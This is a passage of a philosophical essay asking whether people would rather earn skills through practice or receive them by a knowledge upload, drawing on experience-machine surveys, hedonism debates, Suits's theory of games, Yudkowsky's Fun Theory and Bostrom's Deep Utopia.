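Other people matter at least as much. In Weijers's newer surveys, the share choosing reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent when participants couldn't reach their families and friends either way. Those who leave De Brigard's machine also lose everyone they know, so a student who prefers to stay may be more attached to those people than to the status quo. Staying for that reason isn't obviously irrational, and it isn't obviously hedonistic either, because she may care about these people (as she takes them to be) and not only about the pleasure of their company.

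Many participants also answered a different question from the one they were asked. According to Buscicchi, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario ignored one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine might break. Löhr reports evidence in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that philosophers' training does not protect them from such biases. In his study, failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

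But these results don't show that people are hedonists. Rowland argues that many people value both pleasure and reality, and give pleasure more weight. Such a person would send Boris to the machine because he will be far happier there, but would still think he loses something by going. This would explain why De Brigard's students were much keener to avoid the prison than the mansion in Monaco, and why 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality for Boris when he would be no less happy there.

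Rowland's own result is weaker than it looks, because of what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters. If two lives are equally pleasant, she should still pick the real one, since she gives up no pleasure and there is a 5 per cent chance that reality is worth having. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. He replies that only one of the 73 explained the choice by saying it made no difference, and that most said something about reality mattering in itself.

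The false-memory upload avoids the freebie problem, because Nadia has to give up 150 units of pleasure to practise. It also avoids some of the machine's complications, because she would keep her friends and stay in the real world, so neither can be her reason for refusing. The pill is the nearest comparison in the surveys, and slightly more than half of Hindriks and Douven's participants accepted it. But nobody in these surveys had to choose between a real and a false history of learning, so they don't show how many people would make Nadia's choice.

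Psychological hedonism is a claim about everybody, so even a small minority who understood the offer and refused it would be a serious problem for it. The surveys suggest that such a minority exists, but a questionnaire can't establish that anyone in it would refuse a real machine.

### Crisp's defence of hedonism

Hedonism about wellbeing could still be true, because the people who refuse may be wrong about what is good for them. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp holds this view. He told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish", but he thinks hedonists have an answer.

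To make the challenge to hedonism as hard as he can, Crisp imagines two lives that feel exactly the same to the people living them. One person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and shows courage, wit and love. The other spends their whole life in an experience machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but almost everyone's first thought is that the novelist's life is better. Shelly Kagan raises the same challenge with the example of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were using him.

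In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Crisp tries to explain this reaction without accepting it. He suggests that people's belief in the value of accomplishment may come from the unreflective practices of their distant ancestors. A group that praised and rewarded its successful hunters would have eaten better, whether or not success was good in itself for the hunters. He also appeals to the paradox of hedonism, that people usually get more pleasure by aiming at something else. A chess player who cares about winning enjoys the game more than one who keeps checking whether he is having fun. Believing that accomplishment matters for its own sake can therefore be good for people even if the belief is false.

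On this account, the people in Bradford's utopia would enjoy the challenges they set themselves more if they thought the challenges were worth meeting. Similarly, Nadia would be proud because she thought earning the skill was worth something, and on Crisp's view that belief would be a useful mistake.

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonism in another way, suggesting that people prefer the first of Crisp's lives because it does more for the rest of the world, which is a moral advantage and not a benefit to the person living it. This explanation is reasonable for the novelist, but it doesn't apply to uploads. Nadia plays equally well however she learned, so her audience gains nothing from her 1,000 hours.

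One answer to Crisp is that pleasure was also useful to our ancestors, so his explanation would equally discredit the belief that pleasure is good. A hedonist can reply that we have other evidence for that belief, because we can feel that pleasure is good when we get into a warm bath on a cold night. Feeling can't show us that a real accomplishment is better than a perfect imitation, since the two feel the same.

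The better answer is to accept this reply but point out that it only gives a reason to think that pleasure is good, which hardly anyone denies. Hedonism also claims that nothing else is good. Crisp stipulates that his two lives feel the same, so the person living the first life couldn't feel a difference even if real accomplishment were also good. Her inability to feel one is therefore no evidence that accomplishment has no value.

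Hedonists could fall back on the principle that what people never experience can't affect how well their lives go, which many find plausible when they hear it stated. But Weijers says that when he asks people who aren't trained philosophers, their answers to the general question often conflict with their answers about a particular case, such as whether someone's life goes worse if others insult him behind his back and he never feels any effect. If ordinary judgements about cases are unreliable, judgements about this principle seem no more reliable.

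Crisp has shown that hedonism about wellbeing is consistent with people wanting to learn the hard way, and that they might want to even if it did them no good. So their preference is weaker evidence against hedonism than Nozick's readers used to think. It is still some evidence, because explaining how people could be mistaken about accomplishment gives no reason to think they are.

### Choosing other people's futures

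Nadia's choice affects only her own life, but someone planning an education system could be choosing for millions of children. Given the figures in the ledger, hedonic maximisation would require the planner to give them all the upload with false memories, without telling them, so that each child would grow up proud of work they had never done.

People who think this would be wrong needn't reject hedonism about wellbeing. They may believe that the children would have more pleasant and therefore better lives, but that nobody has the right to deceive them or make this choice for them. A strict hedonic maximiser would answer that deception is bad only when it causes pain or prevents pleasure, and that in this case it does neither.

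Yudkowsky thinks that such things matter even if nobody ever finds out. When he considers where to steer the future, he cares about both how people would feel and "whether they got there as a result of their own efforts". His main concern is freedom, and he dislikes the idea of a hidden puppet master arranging people's lives, even if they are happy. This is a strong objection to the planner but a weaker one to Nadia, who would be choosing the upload for herself.

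There is some evidence that people share his dislike of a future devoted to pleasure. Inglis (2021), whose study Buscicchi describes, asked students at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every being capable of feeling is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, without simulating a world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future that people should want to achieve.

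This result concerns the third target more directly than Nozick's question does, because Inglis asked about the future of everyone. But Buscicchi suggests that the students may have imagined the machine as boring, which it couldn't be, or found endless intoxication disgusting. They also had no particular alternative to compare it with. Very few people would want the future Inglis described, but many might accept one with much more pleasure and somewhat less struggle than the present.

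### Theories that count the preference

Hedonism has two main rivals as a theory of wellbeing, and either could explain why practising might be better for Nadia than the upload with false memories.

Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If Nadia wants to have earned her place in the quartet, then practising satisfies her desire and the false memory doesn't, although she would never know. A desire theorist therefore doesn't need to show that effort is valuable in itself. It is enough that Nadia wants to make it. (Some philosophers hold instead that what matters is believing that one has what one wants. On their theory the false memory would do just as well.)

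The philosopher Simon Keller gives effort a larger role in a theory of this kind. He thinks achieving a goal makes a person's life better, and more so "the greater the effort required", as von Kriegstein quotes him. On his view, if two people complete a marathon and one has only one leg, that runner benefits more. Doug Portmore doesn't think effort is the right measure. Someone who does very easy sums on paper works harder than someone who uses a calculator, but Portmore thinks the extra work only makes the job more tedious. If he is right, practice could be worth more to Nadia when it is hard than when it is merely repetitive.

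Desire theories don't support learning when a person doesn't want to learn. On these theories, if Neo is happy with his upload and has never wished to train, his life is no worse without training. They also imply that the minority who would like to enter the experience machine would be better off inside it. Buscicchi points out that this conflicts with the common view that life in the machine isn't good, so the machine is a problem for desire theories too.

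According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list usually includes pleasure, and may include friendship, knowledge and achievement. If achievement is on it, Anthony's training was good for him even if he did it only to please his parents, and Neo has missed something even if he doesn't care. Bradford's view is similar, but she also tries to explain why achievement belongs on the list.

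Nadia's reasons to practise depend on which items are on the list. If it contained only pleasure and knowledge, an upload that really gave people knowledge would supply both, and her only reason to practise would be whatever pleasure practising brought her. Adding achievement to the list would not mean that learners should always refuse uploads, because the time saved may bring them more of the other goods.

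## Goals that are good to pursue and not only to reach

People choose difficulty most openly in games. A golfer uses a club when she could drop the ball in the hole by hand, and nobody takes this as a sign that she enjoys pain. If people value learning the way she values golf, they can want the struggle without wanting to suffer.

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits analysed what the golfer is doing in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper defends a life of play. She has a goal that she could describe without mentioning golf, which is to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. Suits's short definition of playing a game, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He added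 that people would think it irrational to create such obstacles for themselves outside games.

Marathon runners won't take a taxi to the finish line, because then they wouldn't be running. They do buy comfortable shoes, because blisters add nothing to the run. Running also hurts in ways that no shoe prevents. In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2021) counts fighting through that pain as a key challenge of distance racing, but he notes that runners often do it by taking their minds off the pain. They want to overcome it, much as a chess player wants a strong opponent so that she can try to beat him.

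Suits also imagined a utopia like Bradford's, where, as Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* describes it, people get whatever they need at once. A carpenter there could get a house by asking for one, so if she builds it herself, she is playing a game. The Grasshopper concludes that people would have nothing left to do but play games, and that playing games is therefore the ideal of existence. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher reconstructs Christopher Yorke's objection that a utopia can motivate people only if they have a clear idea of how to reach it, and Suits's doesn't give them one. That is a fair objection to a political programme, but as a thought experiment, the utopia removes every practical reason for effort so that people can ask whether any reason remains, and a knowledge upload does the same for learning.

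### Chess after the upload

People can play the same game for different reasons. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls someone an achievement player if she plays to win, whether for the sake of winning or for money or honour. A striving player takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle.

Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. If the two were evenly matched and a professional offered free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his place should accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because he would start winning easily and the games would stop being fun. But during a game, he has to try wholeheartedly to win. A friend's ten-year-old son didn't grasp this about Monopoly. The boy was enjoying his victory so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, he gave his father money in order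 to bankrupt him again.

The free lessons are a slow version of an upload. By Nguyen's reasoning, he could refuse an upload that made only him a champion, but if his wife used it too, their games would be even again. Nguyen thinks players especially value the feeling of working at the limit of their abilities. Hurka objects that a beginner on an easy climb can have that feeling as fully as an expert on a hard one, so Nguyen can't explain, by that value at least, why beginners should bother to improve. Hurka thinks games are worth playing because success in them is difficult by absolute standards. An upload would let a beginner attempt things that are difficult by those standards, so Hurka's view would give Nguyen a reason to want it.

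Suppose two friends upload grandmaster play before their Sunday game of chess. The rules restrict how the pieces move, not how the players learned, so the friends, like Neo and Anthony, would still have a real contest. A button that rearranged the pieces into checkmate would bring about the prelusory goal, but nobody would have won, because winning at chess means reaching checkmate by legal moves. A button that chose perfect legal moves for its owner would suit an achievement player who wanted the prize money and was willing to cheat, but it would leave a striving player with nothing to do.

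Learning chess can itself be a game. Someone may want to become good at chess, but only through study and practice. For her, the upload is like a helicopter ride to the summit, which Hurka remarks in the New Statesman a climber would refuse. The upload would end the game of learning chess, though it would leave chess itself intact.

### A screen that shows "YOU WIN"

Yudkowsky's essay "High Challenge" (2008) describes what happens when people forget that some goals are good to pursue and not only to reach. He imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. Games take effort, so programmers write software to help players who get stuck. It then seems wasteful for one programmer to make the game harder while another makes it easier. By the same reasoning, if people play to collect gold and experience points, the game should hand these over.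 Eventually players stare forever at a screen that shows "YOU WIN", or perhaps have a robot do it for them.

People do not play computer games for the gold. One reader commented that the most fun came just after improving enough to overcome a challenge that had been too hard before, and that increasing a number in a computer was an empty thing to care about. Yudkowsky suggests that people who talk of getting rid of work should aim to replace low-quality work with high-quality work. He also thinks that a goal people can finish is a poor purpose for a very long life, and that they need goals that are "good to pursue and not just good to satisfy".

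Yudkowsky makes a large exception. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and an alien superintelligence offers her the cure for thirty dollars. He says she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have had solving the problem. *Fun Theory*, a guide to the essay's series, warns against maximising only one of the things people value. That warning is usually about pleasure, but it also applies to struggle.

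The researcher would still lose the chance to make the discovery. In *Joy in Discovery*, Yudkowsky distinguishes telling one's civilisation something new, which only one person can do, from finding something out for oneself. Anyone can have the second pleasure, however many people already know the answer, provided they avoid what he calls spoilers. Giving someone a true and useful answer can therefore deprive her of the pleasure of finding it. One commenter replied that people can look up a solution and still make a discovery, because discovery is the moment when things fit together. This suggests a gentler kind of upload for a student of Euclid. It would insert the definitions and the lines of the proof but not the understanding, so she could still have the pleasure of seeing why the proof works.

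### Two histories with the same ending

Yudkowsky puts the difference between the cure and the game in terms of dimensions. Some values are over "3D states", meaning how the world is at one moment, and others are over "4D states", meaning how it goes over a stretch of time. Write a history as the series of states it passes through, from *s*₀ at the start to *s*ₜ at the end. Someone who cares only about the final state gives the history the value

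*V* = *u*(*s*ₜ),

so two histories that end in the same state must be equally good. Someone who cares about the path gives it the value

*V* = *f*(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

and can prefer one of them to the other.

The cancer cure doesn't quite fit the first formula. Someone who cared only about the final state would not mind whether the cure came this year or in twenty years, but patients would mind very much. Curing cancer also differs from playing a game, because it hardly matters who does the work.

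Hedonism doesn't fit the first formula either, since it counts the pleasure and pain in every moment of a life. To depart from hedonism, a person has to care about something in the history besides pleasure and pain, such as whether the effort produced the result. Suppose that on the last night of Anthony's training, a bolt of lightning wipes out his skill and, by a coincidence like the one in Davidson's swamp, replaces it with an identical one. He sleeps through it, and every moment of his life feels the same as it would have without the lightning. If this history seems a little worse than the original, that is because his training no longer explains his skill.

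One reader of "High Challenge" doubted that the distinction between states and histories was meaningful, because memories are physical. Anthony's brain contains a record of his training, so a description of the final state already includes the path. The reader could think of no end state that was worth less than the history leading up to it. This argument works in general only if the whole history can be recovered from *s*ₜ. Any value that depended on the history would then depend on the final state alone, and the two formulas would be equivalent.

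Memories don't make this possible, because Nadia could end up with the same memories from practising as from an upload that included a false memory of practice. Memories can also be lost. A woman with advanced dementia may remember nothing of bringing up three children, but few people would say that it is now as if she had never done it. The state of the whole universe may still include some trace of what really happened, but that trace would matter only because of what happened, just as a receipt matters only because of the payment it records.

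### A solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if the development of superintelligent machines went well and no practical purpose required human effort any more. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do people's jobs, and deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason even to improve themselves. For example, tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and machines could edit new knowledge and skills into their brains.

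Bostrom's solved world includes effortless knowledge uploads. He told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that a machine would have to read the connections in a person's brain, interpret what they encode, work out how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the personality too much, and then alter the connections. He thinks this will take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists, reading, thinking and talking remain the best way to learn.

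Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such a world, partly because life there could be full of pleasure and beauty. He also thinks people could have artificial purpose, an idea close to Suits's answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* describes this as choosing arbitrary goals and constraints that give life structure, as video games do for some people now.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that even games would survive. Suppose scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could tell any weightlifter exactly what she would lift after one year or two. Among the few most gifted lifters, the one who followed the perfect programme most strictly would win, perhaps because a rival missed a session for his mother's funeral. This would spoil the sport for spectators, but the lifters would still have to do the work. Most people who enter a marathon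 already know that they won't win and roughly how long they'll take, and they still have to run 26 miles. Predictable results would disappoint achievement players more than striving players.

Hammerton raises the more serious difficulty that some people will still ask what the point is. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but wants an account of how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning, which Bostrom doesn't give.

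Games can give people the struggle of work but can't easily make them needed. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would do some good. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of solution "a little gimmicky". Knowledge uploads alone wouldn't stop people from being needed. A doctor who learned medicine by upload would still be needed as long as people fell ill, and Calum Chace expects that solving problems will keep revealing new ones.

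Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) criticizes Bostrom for relying too much on what people now think about purpose. Research on learned industriousness partly supports this criticism. If people came to like effort because it so often brought rewards, those who grew up in a world where it never did might not miss it, though that wouldn't show they had lost nothing.

### A real challenge or a pretence

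If a learner could have a skill in seconds, her years of practice may look like play-acting. Suits raises this problem near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he describes utopians who decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. According to Research Outreach, Deborah Vossen thinks a utopia of games would probably end in oblivion or delusion.

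Unlike the utopians, a climber doesn't have to be deluded. She knows she could take a helicopter, but the cliff is just as steep and, once she chooses to climb it, she can really fail. She would be pretending only if she claimed that climbing was the only way to the top. Similarly, someone who practises the violin in a world of uploads can admit that she could have uploaded the skill, and that she wanted to find out whether she could learn it by practising. If it is reasonable to want to climb a mountain on foot, it is reasonable to want to master kung fu through training.

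But it is hard to keep struggling when an easy way out is always available. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* quotes one of Yudkowsky's principles, that a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, "even if the cheat is diligently refused". The charity experiments fit this principle, since people were less willing to suffer for a cause when they could see an effortless way to raise the same money. The challenge may still be just as hard, but people will probably give it up if it feels pointless.

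People can deal with this by putting the shortcut out of reach. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines of utopia don't operate, so that a climber who falls really dies. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if she is lying in a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. Learners seldom need stakes that high. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* recalls that a character's death in that online game could wipe out hours of effort. It describes this as infuriating but less harmful than a stubbed toe, and considers it about the right penalty for a mistake. A violinist could get a similar effect by joining a club that bans the cable, or by promising to play a duet in June.

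### When to take the upload

This suggests that a person should take the upload if she wants the skill only for what it lets her do, or if other people would suffer while she learned. She should learn the slow way if she also wants the learning itself and the delay would do others little harm. She can test her motive by imagining, as Nguyen does with his racquetball lessons, that somebody offers her a free shortcut. If her first feeling is relief, she probably wants only the result.

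Medical skills are the clearest case for the upload. A junior doctor learning to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe will be slow at first and will sometimes get it wrong. She may love learning it, but her patients suffer from her delays and mistakes, as they do with Tillson's surgeon, so she should use the cable.

Whether to upload a language depends on why the learner wants it. A nurse who starts a job in Oslo on Monday should upload Norwegian. A man who is learning Welsh because his grandparents spoke it, and who looks forward to his class on Thursdays, would lose the class if he uploaded the language. He might upload only the tables of mutations (the changes Welsh makes to the first letters of words) and keep the conversations. That would replace low-quality work with high-quality work, but it could still make the class worse, because complaining about mutations may be how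 the students become friends. The EverQuest player thinks that removing the game's tedious travelling and waiting made it worse, because doing them together was part of the fun.

Slow learning makes most sense for musical instruments, since amateurs usually play for the sake of playing and nobody is waiting for them to get better. But playing and learning to play are separate activities, as they are in chess. If a woman takes up the clarinet to play Mozart's quintet with four friends, she can upload the technique, and the five of them will still have to listen to one another and argue about the tempo. If she wants to see how good she can get by her own work, she should practise.
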